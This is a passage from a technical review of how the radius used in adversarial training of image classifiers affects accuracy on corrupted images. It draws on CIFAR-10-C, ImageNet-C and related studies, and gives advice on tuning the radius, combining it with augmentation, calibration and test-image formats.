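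Even so, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on noisy images far better for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. For Gaussian noise, R² was 0.84 with adversarial training and about zero with standard training. Li and colleagues suggest that noise lowers the accuracy of standard networks by very different amounts, while adversarial training limits the drop and so makes the networks more alike. The comparison is a little uneven because the figures for standard networks come from an earlier study that transformed the accuracies before fitting a line.

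High adversarial accuracy is harder to achieve on corrupted images than on clean ones. For the 8/255 networks on CIFAR-10, it was on average 18 points lower on shifted images than on clean ones, with drops of 9 points for Gaussian noise, 30 for fog and 32 for contrast. On ImageNet, the fitted line for fog has a slope of roughly 0.1, so a network with ten more points of adversarial accuracy on clean images would have only about one more point on foggy images. These figures are relevant when an attacker is expected to tamper with foggy images, but they are a poor guide to a network's accuracy on foggy images without an attack.

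The few networks outside the three main groups show how far adversarial accuracy and accuracy on shifted images can diverge. One is a ResNet-18 from Kireev's group, trained with RLAT and AugMix. Its accuracy was 0.1% under an 8/255 attack and 80.3% on shifted images, compared with 49.4% and 64.6% for a ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255. The RLAT network may still resist much smaller attacks well, since RLAT trains for those.

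Li and colleagues also calculated how much of such a difference goes beyond clean accuracy, using a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the straight line fitted to a group of networks, so the result is positive when a network does better on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts. It was +4.0 points for the RLAT network and −1.1 for the PGD network. Higher clean accuracy therefore accounts for 10.6 points of the RLAT network's 15.7-point lead on shifted images, and the other 5.1 are an additional gain. AugMix contributed to both parts, so the comparison overstates what a smaller perturbation would achieve alone.

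### 6,466 architectures at one radius

*Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied only the architecture. The networks repeat a small building block with six connections. Each connection can be a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a direct link or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

Every architecture was trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255, using the same settings and three random seeds. Including two further datasets, the project took about 107,000 GPU hours.

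They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the architectures' adversarial accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and their accuracy on each corruption at its worst severity. The coefficient is 1 if the two measures put the architectures in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. All the networks were trained at 8/255, and the column headings give the radius of the test attack.

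| Corruption | PGD accuracy at 3/255 | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Frost | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| Pixelation | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| JPEG compression | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.995 | 0.984 |
| Brightness | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| Defocus blur | 0.993 | 0.983 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.993 | 0.981 |
| Motion blur | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Zoom blur | 0.992 | 0.978 |
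| Shot noise | 0.984 | 0.965 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.981 | 0.961 |
| Impulse noise | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| Fog | 0.916 | 0.918 |
| Contrast | −0.555 | −0.574 |

Except for contrast, these correlations are extremely high, most likely because some architectures learn better than others. The correlation between clean and PGD accuracy was 0.985, so adversarial accuracy adds little information beyond clean accuracy in this collection.

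Results from an earlier group, which tested the same architectures after standard training, support this reading. The standard networks' clean accuracy ranked the architectures in almost the same order as PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with a coefficient of 0.970. The standard networks' PGD accuracy was a much poorer guide to which architectures would resist attacks after adversarial training, with a coefficient of 0.382.

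The collection also includes some very weak designs. Among architectures with four of the six connections missing, the most robust had 53.2% clean accuracy and 31.9% under PGD at 8/255. The most robust architecture with no connections missing had 79.5% and 48.3%. A network that is inaccurate on clean photographs will usually be inaccurate on snowy or blurred ones too, so the weak designs raise the correlation. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and adversarial rankings agree less closely among the best architectures, which are the ones people would consider using.

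This also explains why Li and colleagues found no such correlation. Clean and adversarial accuracy rise together when only the architecture varies, so either can predict corruption accuracy. When the training method varies too, the two may not rise together, and corruption accuracy mostly follows clean accuracy.

On the contrast corruption, architectures that do better on the other corruptions tend to do worse. This fits the idea that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore faint patterns, although that idea doesn't explain why better architectures would ignore them more. Wu and colleagues describe the networks as no longer robust to either fog or contrast at the worst severity. Low accuracy alone can't explain contrast's negative coefficient, because fog's coefficient is still 0.918.

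The coefficients are slightly higher for the weaker attack on every corruption except fog, probably because accuracy under a weak attack is closer to clean accuracy. These results don't show the effect of training at 3/255, which Wu and colleagues did not try. They conclude that searching for architectures with high adversarial accuracy can also guarantee robustness to distribution shift. This conclusion is too strong given the result for contrast, and it applies only to choosing between architectures at 8/255.

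### A positive correlation alongside a harmful radius

A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Let q stand for the quality of an architecture and ε for the training radius, and suppose that ε is already past the best value for corruptions:

adversarial accuracy = q + g(ε)

corruption accuracy = q − h(ε)

Both g and h increase with the radius ε. At a fixed radius they are constant, so a better architecture raises adversarial and corruption accuracy by the same amount. For a fixed architecture, increasing the radius raises adversarial accuracy and lowers corruption accuracy.

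The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the model. Adversarial accuracy always refers to a test attack of 8/255.

| Architecture | Trained at 1/255: adversarial | Trained at 1/255: corruption | Trained at 8/255: adversarial | Trained at 8/255: corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 76% | 42% | 68% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 46% | 72% |
| C | 14% | 84% | 50% | 76% |

Within each of the two radii, the correlation between adversarial and corruption accuracy is 1, but raising the radius lowers every architecture's corruption accuracy by eight points. Pooling all six networks without regard to radius would therefore give a correlation of about −0.65. Because the sign of the correlation depends on which networks are included, it can't be used to determine how large the radius should be. That requires training the same architecture at several radii with everything else unchanged.

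### Full ImageNet

Real networks show the same combination on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues tested 55 networks on ImageNet-C for their benchmark, ARES-Bench. For eleven architectures, they tested both a standard version and one they had adversarially trained at 4/255 in L∞. Their ImageNet-C score is 100 minus mean corruption error, so higher is better. The last column gives the adversarially trained version's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images.

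| Architecture | ImageNet-C score, standard | ImageNet-C score, 4/255 | Change | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.3 | −8.0 | 34.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 29.6 | 20.6 | −9.0 | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.7 | 24.4 | −6.3 | 46.7% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 18.5 | −21.9 | 39.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.5 | 36.5 | −14.0 | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 53.2 | 38.8 | −14.4 | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 40.7 | −14.7 | 60.1% |
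| ViT-S | 32.0 | 27.8 | −4.2 | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 36.6 | +2.3 | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | 45.1 | 37.1 | −8.0 | 55.6% |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 39.3 | −6.3 | 57.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score for ten of the eleven architectures compared with standard training. Among the eleven adversarially trained networks, however, the correlation between AutoAttack accuracy and ImageNet-C score is about 0.96, calculated from the table. Someone who looked only at these networks could easily be misled into thinking that adversarial robustness improves corruption robustness.

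The size of each change is less reliable than its direction, because Liu and colleagues downloaded most of the standard networks, which may have been trained with different recipes from the adversarially trained versions. This likely affected the Wide ResNet-50. Its standard version scored 17 points higher than the standard ResNet-50, but the difference was only three points after adversarial training. A better recipe for the standard Wide ResNet-50 could explain much of the 21.9 points it lost after adversarial training.

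ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, is the only architecture that gained corruption accuracy. It also lost the least clean accuracy, falling from 75.8% to 73.4%, while ResNet-50 fell from 75.9% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples help vision transformers in the way extra data augmentation would, because these models have few built-in assumptions about images. But the smaller ViT-S lost 4.2 points of corruption accuracy, so not all vision transformers benefit.

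The gain may also depend on a low baseline. With standard training, ViT-B scored 57.5 when pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, 23 points more than without pre-training. In the model-soup experiments, a vision transformer with 82.6% clean accuracy lost nine points of ImageNet-C accuracy when trained at the same L∞ radius. The ViT-B result is therefore weak evidence for using 4/255 with transformers, especially pre-trained ones.

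In ARES-Bench, three versions of ResNet-152 come closest to a series that isolates the effect of the radius, but the 16/255 version comes from another group and has additional denoising layers.

| L∞ training radius | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 78.2% | 30.7 | – |
| 4/255 | 72.4% | 24.4 | 46.7% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 17.5 | 41.0% |

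Clean accuracy and the ImageNet-C score both fall at each step. The network trained at 16/255 is less accurate than the one trained at 4/255 under a 4/255 attack, but more accurate under an 8/255 attack. The different design and recipe could explain part of the difference between the last two rows.

For ResNet-50 at least, results suggest that the recipe matters less than the radius. Liu and colleagues tested two public L∞ ResNet-50s from other groups alongside their own. The three scored 14.9, 15.0 and 15.3, while the standard network scored about eight points higher.

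The network that scored 14.9 comes from a family of ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues trained at many L2 and L∞ radii and released in 2020. This family is much better suited than ARES-Bench to measuring the effect of the radius, because it keeps the architecture the same and includes small radii. The adversarially trained networks in ARES-Bench used radii of 4/255 or more, so their accuracy losses on ImageNet-C don't rule out a gain at a smaller radius. If full ImageNet behaves like ImageNet-100, that gain would be a point or less and would turn into a loss well before 4/255.

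## How to choose settings when corruption robustness is the goal

The best radius depends on the dataset, the corruptions and the other augmentations in use, so each new classifier needs its own search. The results so far support the following procedure:

1. List the corruptions the classifier will face, how often it will face each one, and how much clean accuracy it can afford to lose.
2. Train networks at several radii, each about three times the last, starting far below the values customary in attack research. Include a network with standard training.
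3. If the best network has the smallest or largest radius tried, extend the range in that direction.
4. Choose the radius on validation corruptions that are not part of the final test.
5. Report accuracy on every test corruption as well as the average.

L2 training with a one-step attack is a sensible default for the search. L2 never did worse than L∞ in the tuned comparisons, and one step is enough at small radii.

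### How common corruption has to be

Most classifiers also see plenty of clean images, on which adversarial training usually costs some accuracy. If a share p of the images is corrupted, the expected accuracy at radius ε is

(1 − p) · A(ε) + p · C(ε),

where A is clean accuracy and C is corruption accuracy. On CIFAR-10, L2 training at a radius of 0.1 lowered A by 1.5 points and raised C by 8.8. The two effects cancel when 1.5(1 − p) = 8.8p, which gives a p of about 15%. If only 5% of the images are corrupted, training at this radius lowers expected accuracy by about one point.

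A smaller radius can improve overall accuracy even when corrupted images are rarer. At a radius of 0.01, corruption accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while accuracy on brightened images, a stand-in for clean accuracy, fell by only 0.1. By the same calculation, the break-even share of corrupted images is about 3%, although a difference of 0.1 points is too small to measure reliably with one network. On ImageNet-100, the best L2 network lost 0.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.9 on corruptions, so its break-even share is 25%, but these differences could also partly be chance.

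When an application has a fixed minimum for clean accuracy, the simplest approach is to discard every network below it and compare the rest on corrupted images.

### The range of radii

A reasonable first grid for L2 is 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. On CIFAR-10, corruption robustness is nearly flat from 0.08 to 0.2, so a grid with threefold steps is unlikely to miss the peak by much. Tenfold steps are riskier because, if the only radii near the peak were 0.05 and 0.5, the better one would be 0.05, which is 1.5 points below the best result. One or two extra radii around the best value are then enough, because a finer grid would mostly measure variation between runs.

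The same grid is a good starting point for larger photographs. The available results don't support scaling the radius with the square root of the number of pixel values, which would turn 0.1 on CIFAR-10 into 0.7 on 224-pixel images. The best L2 radius on ImageNet-100 was 0.05 or 0.1. For RLAT, their layered variant of L2 training, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) used a radius of 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet-100, according to their released code and trained networks. However, their L2 search on ImageNet-100 stopped at 0.2, so they never tried 0.7.

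If the best value keeps moving towards zero as you extend the grid, the method probably isn't helping. This happened when Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every ImageNet-100 image, and it is the reason to include standard training in the comparison.

### Validation corruptions

Kireev and colleagues chose the radii for their main results using the 15 test corruptions. They note that many earlier papers, including the AugMix paper, did the same.

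To check whether this had affected the results, they repeated the selection on the benchmark's four extra corruptions for L∞ training, L2 training and RLAT, each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. This gave the same radius as selecting on the test corruptions in five of the six cases. The exception was L∞ training on ImageNet-100, where both radii gave a test accuracy of 47.7%.

They were not surprised, because they were choosing from a short list of radii and the extra corruptions come from the same four groups as the test corruptions. This similarity makes the check less demanding than it looks. Two of the extras, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble test corruptions, but none of the four washes out the whole picture as fog and low contrast do. The validation average is therefore a poor guide to performance on those two, which adversarial training harms most. Anyone who expects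 fog should add a validation corruption that resembles it, preferably real foggy photographs. The validation corruptions should also be weighted to match the expected mix.

The four extra corruptions can't be used for both tuning and testing. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness from one network to another, trains its teacher networks on the 15 usual corruptions and tests the student networks on the four extras. A network whose radius was tuned on the extras would have an unfair advantage in that test.

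Results for each corruption are worth reporting even when someone else has already tested a network trained with the same radius. Croce and colleagues tested three public CIFAR-10 networks from the 8/255 track on 1,000 images with the most severe fog. The networks scored 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for a standard network. The 17-point spread among the adversarially trained networks shows how much results depend on the architecture and the rest of the training.

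### An example with four corruptions

Suppose a roadside camera produces images with fog, low contrast, Gaussian noise and motion blur, all equally often. We can calculate the average accuracy at each L2 radius from the accuracies that Kireev and colleagues report for each corruption. The last column replaces Gaussian noise with defocus blur, as might happen with a better sensor and a worse lens.

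| L2 radius | Fog, contrast, motion blur, Gaussian noise | Fog, contrast, motion blur, defocus blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 72.8% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 78.6% |
| 0.1 | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 68.9% |

If this camera's corruptions include Gaussian noise, the best radius is 0.1, as on the full benchmark, but the gain over standard training is 3.9 points instead of the benchmark's 8.8. At a radius of 0.5, the model would do 3.8 points worse on this camera's images than one with standard training, although it does 4.8 points better on the benchmark average.

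With defocus blur instead, standard training gives the highest accuracy, and every increase in the radius lowers it. Training at a radius of 0.1 still raises accuracy on both kinds of blur by a little over three points each, but it lowers accuracy on fog and contrast by much more.

The choice therefore depends mainly on how common noise is. Training at a radius of 0.1 raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 36.3 points and lowers average accuracy on fog, contrast and motion blur by 6.9 points. If those three are equally common, a radius of 0.1 gives higher overall accuracy than standard training when noise makes up more than about 16% of the images. For a radius of 0.01, the threshold is about 13%. Counting how often noise occurs in a sample of real images would help more with this choice than testing a finer grid of radii.

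### Adversarial training compared with augmentation

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in corruption robustness research, and direct comparisons with adversarial training favor it. In experiments by Kireev and colleagues, AugMix alone reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95.0% on clean images, compared with 83.4% and 93.6% for L2 adversarial training. The gap was much wider on ImageNet-100-C, where AugMix with its consistency loss reached 59.3% and L2 training reached 48.4%. AugMix also raised clean accuracy there from 86.6% to 88.4%.

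Part of AugMix's lead may come from operations that resemble the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues cite Rusak and colleagues' observation that posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks similar to JPEG compression. But overlap with one of the 15 corruptions is unlikely to explain an 11-point lead. AugMix is the better choice for someone who can use only one of the two methods.

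There is usually no need to choose between adversarial training and augmentation, because adversarial training adds robustness beyond what augmentation provides. Kireev and colleagues combined RLAT with four augmentation methods: AugMix; DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through an altered image-to-image network; stylised images, which have the textures of paintings; and adversarial noise training.

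| Dataset and augmentation | Corruption accuracy alone | With RLAT | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DeepAugment | 85.3% | 87.8% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 86.6% | 88.5% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% | 89.6% | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix | 52.3% | 54.8% | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| ImageNet-100, AugMix with consistency loss | 59.3% | 61.1% | 1.8 | −1.3 |
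| ImageNet-100, stylised images | 53.7% | 54.3% | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial noise training | 57.7% | 58.3% | 0.6 | −0.6 |

On CIFAR-10, RLAT alone gained 9.5 points over standard training, so most of its benefit overlaps with what the augmentations already provide. On ImageNet-100, it gained only 1.3 points alone but 2.5 on top of AugMix. The paper doesn't explain the larger gain, and because the ImageNet-100 results come from single runs, it is hard to know how much of the difference is real. A weak result for adversarial training alone is still not a good reason to leave it out of a combination.

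The extra gain tends to be larger on severe corruptions. With DeepAugment on CIFAR-10, RLAT added 0.7 points at the lowest severity and 4.3 at the highest.

Plain L2 adversarial training is a simpler substitute for RLAT. On CIFAR-10-C, it improves the accuracy of basic AugMix almost as much as RLAT does, but less than half as much when AugMix includes the consistency loss.

The radius has to be tuned again when the augmentation changes. With DeepAugment, Kireev and colleagues tried RLAT radii of 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05. Their best value was never at the edge of a grid, so it must have been 0.02, a quarter of the 0.08 that worked best for RLAT alone. A smaller radius makes sense if augmentation already provides some of the stability, because a larger radius then helps less but still reduces clean accuracy.

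A radius chosen for corruptions shouldn't be expected to help with other image changes. Kireev and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-100 networks on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. L2 training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 5.9% to 5.5%, left accuracy on ImageNet-R at 33.2%, and raised accuracy on stylised images by about one point.

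### The strongest current methods

Networks trained with small-radius attacks come close to the best CIFAR-10-C results. In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10-C model available for download from Croce and colleagues was an ensemble of compressed networks with 92.8% accuracy. The best model with adversarial training was the ResNet-18 trained with RLAT, AugMix and the consistency loss. It ranked fourth with 89.6%, slightly ahead of a larger ResNeXt trained with AugMix (89.1%).

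Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They add images from a diffusion model to the training set and give some of them the style of a randomly chosen painting. They reason that generated images have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, which the painting's style replaces. Stylised images score much worse on the standard measure of generated-image quality, but stylising them improved training. The pipeline they describe doesn't include adversarial training, so adding it with a small L2 radius would be a natural experiment.

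Siedel and colleagues name NoisyMix as the top method on RobustBench's CIFAR leaderboards. NoisyMix adds noise and blends of different images to AugMix and its consistency loss. RobustBench's collection of downloadable CIFAR-10 models leaves out some leaderboard entries, including NoisyMix.

On ImageNet-C, the choice of network matters more. The top model in Croce and colleagues' list of downloadable models was a vision transformer with 67.6% accuracy. The best ResNet-50, trained with NoisyMix, scored 53.3%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 39.5%. The list omits at least one stronger result, a vision transformer trained with AdvProp that reached 70.4% in the earlier model-soup experiments.

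Large pre-trained encoders are another option. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a vision transformer with seven billion parameters on images without labels, then froze it and fitted only a linear classifier on ImageNet. This gave the best ImageNet-C result among the encoders it compared, though ImageNet-C is a weaker test for such encoders if their training images included similar corruptions. For large photographs, starting with a strong pre-trained network and good augmentation is likely to improve corruption robustness far more than tuning the radius of a small network. It is an open question whether a small radius still helps such a pre-trained network, and the same search could answer it.

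### Calibration

A system that passes uncertain images to a person, for example, needs reliable confidence as well as accuracy. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of images in bin b and N is the total. Suppose half of the images have an average confidence of 95% but an accuracy of 85%, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 56%. The error is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7%.

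Temperature rescaling, the usual repair, divides the network's raw class scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 88% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5. The predicted class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Kireev and colleagues measured the error on corrupted images before and after rescaling:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted images | After rescaling |
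|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| L2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| RLAT | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| AugMix | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| AugMix with RLAT | 4.5% | 1.3% |

Rescaling a standard network removes almost as much of the error as L2 adversarial training does, and it requires no retraining. Combining the two works better than either alone.

Rescaling can also increase error, because the best T for clean images may not suit corrupted ones. On ImageNet-100-C, the error of AugMix with the consistency loss rose from 1.9% to 4.0% after rescaling. The rescaled network therefore needs a separate check on validation corruptions.

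Networks trained with large radii are better calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but this may not hold on clean ones. Croce and colleagues measured an average calibration error of 21% on clean images for public L∞ networks, compared with 4% for a standard network, and most of the robust networks were underconfident. Low confidence can look like good calibration when corruption lowers accuracy, which may explain part of the improvement on corrupted images. The small radii that suit corruptions worsen calibration only slightly on clean images. L2 training at 0.1 raised calibration error on clean images from 2.9% to 3.7%.

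It therefore makes sense to choose the radius by accuracy and then rescale. Calibration is most useful for choosing between radii whose accuracies are too close to tell apart.

### The file format of the test images

How the corrupted images are stored can change the results more than the training method does. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the benchmark's released files, which are JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions of an image.

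JPEG compression removed most of the benefit of noise training in this test. Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network led a standard one by 27.2 points on uncompressed images held in memory, but by only 3.7 points on the released JPEG files. This is probably because compression changes the fine structure of the noise, and the network had learned to handle the specific kind of noise it saw in training.

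Both versions are valid. Many real cameras record noise first and compress the picture afterwards, as in the released files, while the in-memory version is closer to a system that reads raw sensor data. Every network in a comparison should be tested on the same version, and that version should resemble the images in use. Kireev and colleagues used the released files, so a new ImageNet-100 result from corruptions applied in memory would not be comparable with theirs.

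Resizing can cause similar trouble. Croce and colleagues originally enlarged the ImageNet-C images to 256 pixels and cropped them to 224, although the released images already measure 224 by 224. Removing this step swapped the top two models on their leaderboard.

### When adversarial accuracy also matters

If a system must withstand adversarial attacks as well as common corruptions, its requirements should specify a norm, a test radius and a minimum accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack. The smallest training radius that meets these requirements is usually the best compromise, because corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steadily as the radius increases beyond the value where accuracy peaks. For the ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained, raising the L2 radius to 0.5 loses nearly half of the gain in corruption accuracy, and raising it to 1 removes the gain entirely.

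A larger network and more training images can make the trade-off much smaller. These CIFAR-10 models are all in the collection of Croce and colleagues. Adversarial accuracy is measured under an attack with the norm and radius in the first column, so the L2 figure is not comparable with the L∞ ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, standard training | 94.8% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
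| WRN-70-16, extra images, L2 0.5 | 95.7% | 82.3% | 88.2% |
| WRN-70-16, extra images, L∞ 8/255 | 92.2% | 66.6% | 82.8% |
| WRN-34-10, augmentation strategy, L∞ 8/255 | 88.7% | 57.8% | 80.1% |
| WRN-34-10, large-perturbation method, L∞ 8/255 | 85.3% | 58.0% | 76.8% |

The two WRN-70-16 networks come from the same paper. The one trained to meet the stricter requirement, 8/255 in L∞ instead of 0.5 in L2, has 5.4 points lower corruption accuracy and 3.5 points lower clean accuracy. The L2 network is better than the standard one on all three measures, but the standard network is smaller and had no extra training images.

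The two WRN-34-10 networks resist the 8/255 attack about equally well but differ by 3.3 points in corruption accuracy. The better one comes from a paper on augmentation for adversarial training, and the other from a method designed for larger perturbations, so both augmentation and the effective radius could have contributed to the gap. When several networks meet the adversarial requirement, the one with the highest corruption accuracy is the best choice.

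Adding training images is the most promising way to improve clean, adversarial and corruption accuracy together. On CIFAR-100, extra images in L∞ training of a WRN-70-16 raised clean accuracy by 8.3 points, adversarial accuracy by 6.9 and corruption accuracy by 6.5. Generated images may also work, since Siedel and colleagues note that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench use them.

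The compromise is harder on ImageNet. A wide ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks scored 36.1% on ImageNet-C in the same collection, 3.4 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 with standard training. If only some images could come from an attacker, such as those that strangers upload, it may be better to run a separate adversarially robust network on them and use the network trained with the small radius on the rest.
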